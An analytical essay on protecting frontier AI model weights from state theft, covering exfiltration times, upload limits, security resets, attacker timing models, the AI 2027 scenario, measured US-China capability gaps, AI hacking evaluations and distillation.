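Even a government department can take months to contain a breach. An unidentified hacker broke into the network of FEMA, the US disaster agency, in the summer of 2025. Officials began trying to contain the breach in mid-July and were still trying on 5 September, according to *Hacker stole sensitive FEMA and border patrol data in months-long breach* (Lyngaas and Cohen, 2025). In late August, the homeland security secretary said that no sensitive data had been taken from the department's networks. Less than two weeks later, officials confirmed that the hacker had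 stolen employee data.

An AI company can plan a security reset around a new model. If it stores the model on newly built systems, with new passwords and a new access list, an intruder on the old systems has to get in again before copying it. If entry takes twelve months and copying takes two, as in the example, a fully successful rebuild would raise the time needed to steal the next model from two months back to fourteen. An attacker's agent on the new access list or a compromised supplier would undo much of that gain.

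### Access is not possession

The main reply to the objection is that an intruder who can reach a file still has to move it out of the company's systems, and has to do so again for each new model. This holds even if the company never finds the intruder. The table extends the earlier 23-day example to other file sizes and rates of undetected transfer.

| Size of the weights file | 0.1 megabytes per second | 1 megabyte per second | 10 megabytes per second |
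|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 terabytes | 58 days | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 2 terabytes | 231 days | 23 days | 2 days |
| 10 terabytes | 3.2 years | 116 days | 12 days |

Companies can slow a theft by closing fast connections out of their data centres. Dean considers this the main challenge in protecting weights from criminal groups and insiders. He also defines weights security in terms of delay. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the relevant attackers from stealing the weights in under two months. For a ten-terabyte file, the company would have to keep the undetected outflow below about two megabytes per second.

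The limit has to leave room for customers. Suppose a company sends out one terabyte of text a day and has a one-terabyte model. A thief who used the whole connection could copy the model in a day, but every customer would lose service and somebody would notice. A thief who used only 1 percent of the traffic would need 100 days.

Upload limits also make resets more useful. Suppose that copying a model takes two months, getting back in after a reset takes three, and the company resets its systems by rebuilding them on the day the model is ready. An intruder who was never removed would have the whole file after two months. If the company then resets yearly, a removed intruder has it after five months. If it resets every four months, the intruder can copy for only one month per cycle and finishes after eight, assuming it can resume where it stopped. If the company brings out a better model every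 six months, the copy is of an older model by the time it is finished.

A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building. In 2016, a thief took secret hacking tools from the CIA. The agency noticed only a year later, when WikiLeaks published information about them. An internal review estimated that up to 34 terabytes were stolen, more than three times the size of the largest file in the table (Roskomsvoboda's *Разработавший хакерские инструменты Центр киберразведки ЦРУ допустил собственный взлом и утечки*). According to a former intelligence officer, the tools were in a separate building with tightly restricted entry. But staff shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable storage. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, in 2022.

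### Was AI 2027 right to have only one model stolen?

In AI 2027, China steals a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in early 2027. China does not steal the more capable Agent-3 and Agent-4, even though Dean's forecast has a Chinese spy at the company until August. After the first theft, OpenBrain closes many of its fast connections. Agent-3 is about ten terabytes, so a similar theft would take more than three months, which implies a transfer rate of at most about 1.3 megabytes per second.

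The commenter lc called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice, especially since it could also distil the models from their outputs. One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The team chose one theft partly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make another much harder. They also thought China had less to gain from a second theft, because it was only two or three months behind after the first.

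Greenblatt, who had commented on the scenario before its release, said the later models are not stolen mainly because of upload limits and the difficulty of hiding a large operation. But he had come to disagree with that outcome. He guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights of a later model too, because companies were moving towards smaller models and compression can reduce how much data a thief has to move. He still thought a single theft plausible, though less likely. He also pointed out that the scenario has only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes very good, so stealing two would mean stealing most of them.

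The scenario's outcome also depends on how soon anyone discovers the first theft. Dean expects the US government to find out within a month, and that discovery prompts OpenBrain to tighten its security. The BRICKSTORM victims took more than a year on average to discover their intruders. With a delay like that, OpenBrain would have left its fast connections open until after it had built Agent-3 and Agent-4. An upload limit is therefore much more reliable if a company imposes it before seeing any sign of a theft.

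Greenblatt's remaining argument for the scenario is that AI advances so fast in it that China has time for only a few month-long operations before very powerful systems exist. The value of an upload limit depends heavily on the pace of progress. If copying takes three months and the company releases a new model every year, an intruder with permanent access has the latest model for nine months of each year. If new models come every four months, it has the latest one only a quarter of the time. If they come faster than the intruder can copy them, it has to choose which to steal.

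## Can a patient state wait and steal only the model that matters?

A state can save its best means of attack for the decisive model, but it may lose that means while it waits and end up with nothing. Defenders can make this loss more likely, but they have to start well before the decisive model exists.

The objection is that the average delay across models is the wrong measure if a state needs to steal only one. Suppose a state leaves a company's first ten models alone and steals the eleventh within a week of its completion. By any ordinary measure the company has delayed theft for years, yet the state waited only a week for the model it wanted. The *T* in the formula for the expected lead should then be the theft time for the decisive model, which may be very short if the state has prepared for years.

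### The choice in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice from the attacker's side. In its scenario, China's leading AI project is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and Chinese intelligence agencies are planning to steal OpenBrain's weights. Their hackers think they can do it with help from spies, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders could immediately steal Agent-1, which by early 2026 had made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Or they could wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain's security becoming too strong for them first.

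China waits about half a year before stealing a model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which can triple the pace of the company's algorithmic progress, and Chinese spies are among the few people who know what it can do. The US government adds security requirements to its contract with OpenBrain in February, too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2, so the wait works in China's favor. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails, partly because it waited too long.

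A state has to choose between stealing now and waiting for a better model only if a theft uses up its access. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers that attackers might have only one chance, but says he wouldn't be surprised if they had many, because security is hard. An attacker with many chances can take Agent-1 and come back for Agent-2. The objection about patience assumes that a theft ends the attacker's access, which conflicts with the foothold objection's assumption that access survives. Both can apply to the same state only if it has several ways in and can use up one while saving another.

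### When does it pay to attack?

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, express the trade-off as a formula. Their attacker has one "resource", a means of getting into a particular target, which may combine secret software flaws with a human insider. In each period, such as a year, the attacker sees the current stakes, meaning what a successful attack would gain now, and decides whether to use the resource or save it. The attacker doesn't know what the stakes will be later, only how likely each level is. Four other quantities matter:

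- Persistence, *P*, is the chance that the resource still works in the next period if the attacker does not use it.
- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker does use it.
- The discount factor, *w*, is the present value of a gain that comes one period later. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.
- The threshold is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker uses the resource.

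Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given period, and *G* the average gain when they do. The value *V* of holding the resource is then:

*V* = *q*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

The first term covers the periods in which the attacker strikes, gains *G* and may keep the resource. The second covers the periods in which the attacker waits. Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = *qG* / [1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*)]

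This matches the equation in the paper and reproduces the values in its tables. The best threshold maximizes *V*. By the first equation, striking at stakes *s* is worth *s* + *wSV* and waiting is worth *wPV*, so the attacker should strike when *s* is at least *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, which is the future value the attacker expects to lose by using the resource.

Waiting is therefore most attractive when unused access lasts, when using it would probably destroy it, and when a few rare events have much higher stakes than the rest. Frontier models seem to fit the last condition. Banerjee argues that a frontier model's weights add little if publicly downloadable models are only a couple of months behind, but that an unreleased model that speeds up AI research could let a lagging country leap ahead.

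### A worked example

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the model with a die roll that sets the stakes in each period from 1 to 6. This example uses their die and discount factor of 0.9 but sets stealth at 0.1, because moving terabytes out of a company is likely to expose the route. At a persistence of 0.9 and a threshold of 4, the attacker strikes half the time and gains an average of 5 per strike. The value of the resource is 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.36), or 4.55. The table gives the value for every threshold.

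| Threshold | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 4.22 | **3.92** |
| 3 | 4.48 | 3.80 |
| 4 | **4.55** | 3.42 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.74 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.64 |

An attacker with long-lived access should wait for a roll of 4 or higher, while one with short-lived access should accept a 2 or higher. If the attacker waits for a 6, its chance of getting one before losing access is 67 percent with long-lived access but only 29 percent with short-lived access.

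The main answer to the objection is that a company can shorten the life of any access a state is saving by often replacing its software, passwords and access lists. This pushes the state towards stealing earlier, less valuable models. The drawback is that thefts happen sooner, as the chance of an attack in the first period rises from 50 to 83 percent, while the value of the access to the thief falls by only 14 percent.

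The result also holds when the stakes are far more uneven. If the faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best threshold is 16 at the higher persistence and 8 at the lower, and the thief's resource loses 31 percent of its value. Even at a threshold of 8, the thief still skips half of all models.

Better detection can give a thief more reason to wait. If a company notices thefts quickly and then rebuilds everything, it lowers the thief's stealth, which raises the best threshold for striking. In Axelrod and Iliev's table, where persistence is 0.8, an attacker with a stealth of 0.7 should strike at any stakes, while one with a stealth of 0.1 should wait for stakes of at least 3. A company that reacts strongly to thefts but leaves unused entry points open for years therefore gives a state good reason to be patient. Detection still hurts the thief overall, but it works better when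 combined with regular resets.

### Has China been patient before?

One of Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases is China's control of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and cars. In September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later, China stopped exporting rare earths. It controlled 97 percent of the world's exports, and Japan bought half of them. Japan released the captain within three days.

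China's power to cut off rare earth supplies had high persistence, because other countries had been willing to close their own mines and buy from China. It had low stealth, because using it revealed the danger and led Japan, the United States and others to invest in production elsewhere. Under the model, such a resource should be used only when the stakes are very high. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved it for something more important than a dispute over a trawler captain.

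They also discuss the Chinese army's routine hacking of American companies, which continued when the stakes were ordinary and was often discovered. They suggest that China may have expected to lose its access soon, or expected some victims not to notice for years.

Both cases count only weakly against the idea that a state always waits for the best moment. Axelrod and Iliev judged the rare-earth decision with hindsight and may have overestimated how much China lost by it. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, during a trade dispute with the United States, and some carmakers had to halt production. A University of Kent blog post also points out that the paper's case studies never assign values to the variables, so they don't test the formula, though the post describes the concepts as very useful.

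### What changes when the stakes keep rising

New AI models are usually more capable than old ones, which favours waiting. The die's rolls have no such trend, and Axelrod and Iliev explicitly leave aside stakes that depend on what came before.

Suppose that each new generation of models is worth twice as much to a thief as the last, and that the sixth is decisive. Waiting one more generation multiplies the thief's expected gain by 2*wP*, where *w* is the discount factor and *P* is persistence from one generation to the next. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting increases the expected gain whenever persistence is above about 0.56. The table keeps stealth at 0.1.

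| Persistence per generation | Thief's best plan | Chance that unused access lasts until the sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wait for the sixth model | 59% |
| 0.8 | Wait for the sixth model | 33% |
| 0.7 | Wait for the sixth model | 17% |
| 0.5 | Steal the first model | 3% |

Rising stakes make the objection stronger, because a thief with a persistence of 0.7 now waits for the most valuable model. But lower persistence helps the defender even if the thief's plan doesn't change. When persistence falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the thief still waits, but its chance of success drops by more than two-thirds.

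Evidence on real persistence is mixed. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study of flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, in which other people independently found only 3 to 5 percent of them within three years. Such a flaw, if kept secret, would almost certainly still work a year later. Footholds in company networks seem less durable. The intrusions that Google investigated lasted 393 days on average. If they ended at a constant rate, persistence over a four-month generation would be about 0.73. A thief that relied on one such foothold would do best to wait for the sixth model and would succeed about one time in five.

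The browser figures also date from a time when people did most of the searching for flaws. Axelrod and Iliev predict that as more effort goes into finding flaws, each one will stay usable for less time, so attackers will use them sooner. They based this on the growing market in secret flaws, but AI systems that search software for weaknesses should have the same effect on a larger scale. These systems can also find new flaws for the attacker, so a state that loses some of its tools may be able to replace them.

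The model's most doubtful assumption here is that the state has only one resource. A state with ten independent ways in, each with a persistence of 0.73, has a 91 percent chance that at least one lasts until the sixth AI model. At a persistence of 0.5, the chance is still 27 percent. Independent ways in are hard to get, though, because moving the weights to newly built systems can close many of them at once.

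Dean's forecast for AI 2027 gives an example with human agents. When the leading American company tightens security in early 2027, the number of employees with access to its most important secrets falls from 2,000 to 300 within four months, and the number of foreign agents among them falls from 20 to 3. Each agent has only a 15 percent chance of keeping that access, but the foreign state still has it through the three who remain. Waiting is therefore a much better strategy for the few states that can maintain many agents and tools than for anyone else.

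### How would a state know which model is decisive?

The calculation assumes that the thief knows to wait for the sixth model. Real planners would have to guess, and the same scenario shows how they could guess wrong. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, using what may be its only chance. Within weeks the stolen model is second-best, because in March OpenBrain makes several algorithmic breakthroughs and builds Agent-3, which is better than any human at programming.

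The boundaries between models can also be blurred. OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously and updates its weights every day, so a thief who copies it on Monday has a slightly outdated model by Tuesday. No announcement marks the day the model becomes good enough to matter.

The most valuable models may also be the ones outsiders know least about. Banerjee writes that if a company had an internal model that made its AI research five times faster, a thief could run it to speed up its own research by the same factor. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* likewise describes strong incentives to steal internal models. Nobody outside the company can test such a model, so a patient state needs spies to identify it and a way to steal it, and has to maintain both while it waits.

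Governments and companies sometimes make it easier to guess which model matters. When the US National Security Agency warned about encryption in December 2026, it effectively told foreign intelligence services that the AI companies had something worth stealing, though that might be a file of research results rather than a model. In the same week, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warned against letting AI systems improve themselves without human oversight (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). A foreign analyst could read his warning as a sign that such systems are close, or as general caution.

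A state that waits also gives up whatever it could have done with earlier models. If a stolen model would speed up the state's own AI research, a gain today is worth much more than the same gain one generation later. At a discount factor of 0.5, the thief should steal the first model even with a persistence of 0.9, because waiting multiplies its expected gain by only 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. The discount factor is therefore as important as persistence, and it depends on how urgent the state thinks the race is.

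### Chips to run the stolen model

A stolen model is of little use to a state that can't run enough copies of it. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported a dispute over how quickly China was catching up. Some argued that better test scores didn't show China had solved its problems with computing power and infrastructure.

In AI 2027, China's project has about half of OpenBrain's processing power when it steals Agent-2, and its mixture of chips is on average worse and harder to connect. With Agent-2's help, the project takes about a month to use them almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. A state that waits has to solve these problems while the leader is already using the decisive model, though it could have solved many of them in advance if it had stolen an earlier one.

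This argument against waiting is fairly weak. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6 percent of its computing power, so a thief with half as much computing power could run the same number on 12 percent of it. Having less computing power would hinder the thief more in training a successor. If a state expects to have many more chips next year, it has less reason to steal a model now.

### Can defenders wait too?

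If thieves mostly want one model, a company could avoid years of slower research by working openly until that model is close and only then locking down. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considered this idea in the "Lock down the labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He granted that the theft of GPT-4 hardly mattered and that companies needed to protect the weights of a future artificial general intelligence. But he thought they might build it as soon as 2027, which left little time to prepare. He also thought they were already developing the methods for it, which would need strong protection years before the weights did.

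Whether a late lockdown works depends on how quickly a company can carry it out. Dean assumes that going from level 3 to level 5 on RAND's scale takes about twelve months, even as a top government priority. At a workshop on AI security in November 2024, organisers asked participants whether they agreed that it would take less than six months if AI security became the government's first defence priority, with a budget above $100 billion. Of the 27 people who answered, 15 disagreed and 6 agreed. In a second poll, ten participants gave a 33 percent chance that the US government would raise security to level 5 within six months of learning that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills. The groups were small and nobody has tried such a lockdown, but the answers suggest that a company can't count on a quick one. RAND wrote in 2024 that, if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient security would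 need investments "starting today".

The defender also has to predict when the decisive model will arrive. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 6 and 30 months from now, and hardening takes 12 months. A company that starts today has a 25 percent chance of finishing too late. The chance rises to 50 percent if it waits six months, which means finishing on the model's expected arrival date, and to 75 percent if it waits a year. Starting early reduces the risk that the decisive model is stolen, and the modest slowdown in research it causes matters little against a slow rival.

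A lockdown at a known date also affects when the thief strikes. A state that expects to lose its access next month gains nothing by waiting, so it should steal whatever model is available, however low the stakes. This helps the defender if the deadline falls long before the decisive model appears, because the state uses its access on something less important, but it hurts the defender if the deadline falls shortly after. Anthropic's July 2027 deadline for security improvements may be an example of the harmful case, because the company thinks its systems could plausibly automate top research teams' work a few months earlier. If both dates hold, a state with access to Anthropic's systems would have a strong reason to steal the weights between them.

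A company can avoid betting on one date by tightening security a little with every generation. Suppose that a thief's unused access normally has a persistence of 0.9, meaning a 90 percent chance of surviving from one model to the next, and that the sixth model is decisive. If the company lowers persistence to 0.7 from the start, the thief has a 17 percent chance of still having access at the sixth model. If it instead waits and imposes a severe lockdown just before the sixth model, removing 90 percent of the remaining access, the chance is 7 percent. But if the lockdown comes too late, the chance is 59 percent. If the lockdown is equally likely to be on time or late, the average is 33 percent, about twice as high as with steady tightening. The lockdown is better only if the company is at least 80 percent sure of finishing it in time.

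## How soon do rivals reach the same capability without stealing the weights?

Chinese developers have recently matched released American models after about four to eight months, depending on the test. If that continues, a model whose weights are protected for years will have a Chinese equivalent for most of that time. The objection is weaker for models that companies don't release, and would be weaker still if a chip shortage slowed China down.

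### Why a fast rival limits the value of delay

Under the competing-routes formula, even perfect security can't extend the expected lead beyond the rival's average catch-up time. If a rival needs 4 months on average to catch up, raising the mean theft time from 3 months to 12 adds only 1.3 months to the expected lead.

Some security experts expected rivals to catch up quickly with Anthropic's Mythos models. In *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (June 2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicts that other models will match them within months, and open-source ones slightly later. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said that April that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months".

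### What the measured gaps compare

A common way to measure the gap between rivals is to take a new model, find the most recent leading model it matches, and count the months between their releases. Many studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on the developer's servers. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the results are also useful evidence of the gap between the two countries.

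In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and V4-Pro, from its competitor DeepSeek. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and also had it attack simulated networks. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests general ability. CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro in April and published the result in May. It finished assessing GLM-5.2 in July. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate for open and closed models in May.

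Two further figures compare Chinese models with American ones. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average since 2023. The most recent figure is for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* attributes that figure to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

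| Source | Comparison | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open against closed models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro against the frontier | General | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro against closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against American models | Hacking | 4 months |
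| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 against leading American models | Hacking | 4 months |
| Just Security | Chinese against American models, average since 2023 | General | 7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. V4-Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's broad set of tests but only five on AISI's short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the same short tasks and nearly seven on the longest simulated attack. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

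The gap has probably narrowed, though not steadily. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, says in CFR's July 2026 podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* that China was 18 months behind when ChatGPT came out, then nine, then twelve, and is now perhaps six. China also has several developers that could be the first to catch up. *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven with formidable open-weight models.

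These figures measure how long China took to catch up by all the routes it used, possibly including theft. If a Chinese developer secretly used stolen weights, catching up without them would have taken longer than the measured gap. Nobody has publicly shown such a theft, so the measured gap is the best available estimate.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

The measured gaps start when a company releases a model, but a thief can steal it as soon as the weights exist. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese developer releases an equally capable model in August. The measured gap is four months, but a thief who took the American model in January would have had it seven months before the Chinese release.

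The Chinese developer may also have finished its model well before August. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China privately had very good models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, notes that Chinese companies seem to be moving from open release to keeping their best models proprietary. If the developer in the example finished in June, the true gap was five months. The published figure therefore understates the gap only if the leader holds its models back longer than its rival does.

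The method can also miss a recent jump by the leader. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, CAISI could call it four months behind in hacking because it equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. But Mythos Preview was ten weeks old by then, and GLM-5.2 was far less capable. AISI warned that its own result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the latest jump.

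How far behind a rival is at a given gap in months depends on how fast models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55 percent as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 percent as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend. If the faster pace lasts, a four-month lead will mean a larger gap in capability than it did before.

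### How long Mythos Preview's lead lasted

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. AISI's tests included "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

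OpenAI, an American rival, matched Anthropic's Mythos within weeks with GPT-5.5. AISI counts GPT-5.5 as an April model too, and found that it was the second to complete one of these simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Sceptics cited the two models' similar results on a range of tests as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have built GPT-5.5 in response to Anthropic's April announcement, because there was too little time. The two companies were probably developing the same ability independently.

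Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, was the first Chinese model to finish "The Last Ones" in published tests. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it succeeded once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. That average is much closer to Opus 4.6's than to Mythos Preview's, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind by its average and three by its best attempt. The simulation has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms.

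GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then compared the two models on ExploitBench, where a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a harder Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 scored 4 percent, Mythos Preview 6 percent, and Kimi K3 zero (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*).

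On this evidence, a Chinese developer took a little over four months to match Mythos Preview at building attacks, and nearly five to make the result available to everyone. Both times are shorter than six months, the shortest period Graham gave.

The frontier advanced after April, so a rival that matched an April model was still behind it. By July, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones". Baptista and Chen report unverified figures from Z.ai comparing its GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. In those figures, the Chinese model was slightly better at finding flaws (84.5 percent against 83.8) but much worse at exploiting them (54.4 percent against 78). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of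 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical.

Defenders used the months before GLM-5.3 arrived to find and fix security flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that partners with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic's essay adds that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. These are Anthropic's accounts of its own programme, and finding a flaw doesn't mean that every user has installed the repair. But a state that stole Mythos Preview in April could have exploited those flaws while defenders were still looking for them. Preventing theft of this model was therefore very valuable during the five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, but would have added very little over the next five years.

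### Could a shortage of chips slow China down?

The main reply to the objection is that China might not keep up this pace, because it has far fewer advanced chips. Developers need chips to train models, run the experiments that lead to better methods, and serve customers. As AI systems take over more of the research, a company with more chips can also run more of these automated researchers.

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power vary, partly because they count different things. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, or about five to one. Schneider puts the ratio between the rest of the world and China at 10 or 12 to one, including chips that each side rents through the cloud. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker,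 will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

In the same essay, published in May 2026, Anthropic claims that it may be possible to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies act quickly. It describes a 2028 scenario in which China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies have just reached. The essay doesn't show how Anthropic derives a number of months from a number of chips, so the range is better read as an informed guess than a forecast.

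The United States would first have to enforce its export controls much better for the guess to come true. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and a senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also legally train models in foreign data centres, because the controls cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap in January by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its essay. Also in January, the Trump administration relaxed its rules and began to consider sales of some powerful chips to China case by case.

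Anthropic's scenario also requires American companies to stop most distillation and China's chipmakers to remain years behind. Both are uncertain, but I think the weakest assumption is that more chips will produce a longer lead in capability. The United States had a large advantage in chips all the while the gap averaged seven months. Anthropic attributes this to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, which let China keep up. That is plausible, but China has used such workarounds for years, so nobody has seen how large the gap would be without them.

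Schneider points out that training a model takes much less computing power than serving it to a large number of customers. A country with few chips could therefore match the best model soon after its release but be unable to run its own on the same scale. He thinks the scale matters more in the long run. But a few copies of a model may be enough to find a dangerous flaw in a power company's software, whereas automating AI research takes a great many. As a reply to the objection that rivals will soon catch up, the shortage of chips therefore works better for a decisive model that speeds up research than for one like Mythos Preview.

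Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that cheap Chinese models are quickly attracting American customers, and tighter controls would weaken the companies that make them. This interest doesn't make Anthropic's claim false, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had his own reasons for estimating a lead of six to nine months in June. But if the recent lead over Chinese developers has typically been six months, Anthropic's range is two to four times as long.

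If Anthropic is right and China becomes slow to catch up without stealing weights, delaying theft becomes more valuable. Anthropic's essay recommends measures on chips, distillation and exports of American AI, but none against the theft of weights. Export controls can do little to extend the lead by themselves if theft is easy. Lengthening the rival's catch-up time from 4 months to 18 adds less than a month to the expected lead when theft takes three months on average, but more than four months when theft takes twelve.

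### What spying saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet atomic bomb is a useful test case because historians know much of what the spies took and what the Soviet Union still had to do. The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later.

The Soviet bomb project's most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In 1945, he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists checked the information with their own calculations and experiments, and their first bomb closely followed the American design. The scientists had been working on a better design, but their political leaders wanted the one that was known to work. In 1951, they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and nearly twice as powerful, so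 they were capable of designing a bomb without the spies.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. On Holloway's estimate, the Soviet Union would have needed five to six years without spies, so espionage shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third. Nobody can check either estimate, but the two agree fairly well.

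Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium. It had to find, mine and purify uranium, build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, and build a chemical plant to extract the plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in 1948. Holloway thinks the uranium supply influenced the date of the first test more than anything else. In 1945 the Soviet army captured more than a hundred tonnes of uranium material in Germany, which may have saved about a year. The low estimate of the time saved by all the spying is also about a year.

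This history gives some support to the hope that export controls will hold China back, since a shortage of chips might limit China as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet Union. But Fuchs stole a design, which is closer to an AI company's algorithmic secrets than to its weights. A thief with the weights has the finished product and needs chips only to run it. Stealing weights should therefore remove a larger share of the lead than Fuchs's theft did, although it can't remove more than five months when a rival is only five months behind.

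American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953 and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. A government that had planned to use its monopoly until 1953 would have had about half the time it expected.

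## If methods and outputs leak anyway, is guarding the weights pointless?

Guarding the weights still delays a rival when methods and outputs leak, because the rival has to use what leaked to train its own model, and training takes chips. A rival with plenty of chips may be delayed so little that guarding the weights hardly matters.

An AI company's rival can gain a lot without stealing the weights, much as the Soviet Union gained from Fuchs's design without stealing a finished bomb. The rival can open accounts, collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, or hire engineers who know how the company built its model. The company can't completely stop either, because customers pay for the answers and engineers change jobs. If a rival can rebuild the model this way in three months on average, raising the mean time to steal the weights from three months to three years adds less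 than six weeks to the company's expected lead.

### What distillation copies

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from an existing one (the teacher). According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term originally meant training the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, but today it usually means training on the teacher's answers. Developers also use the teacher to write practice problems or grade the student's work.

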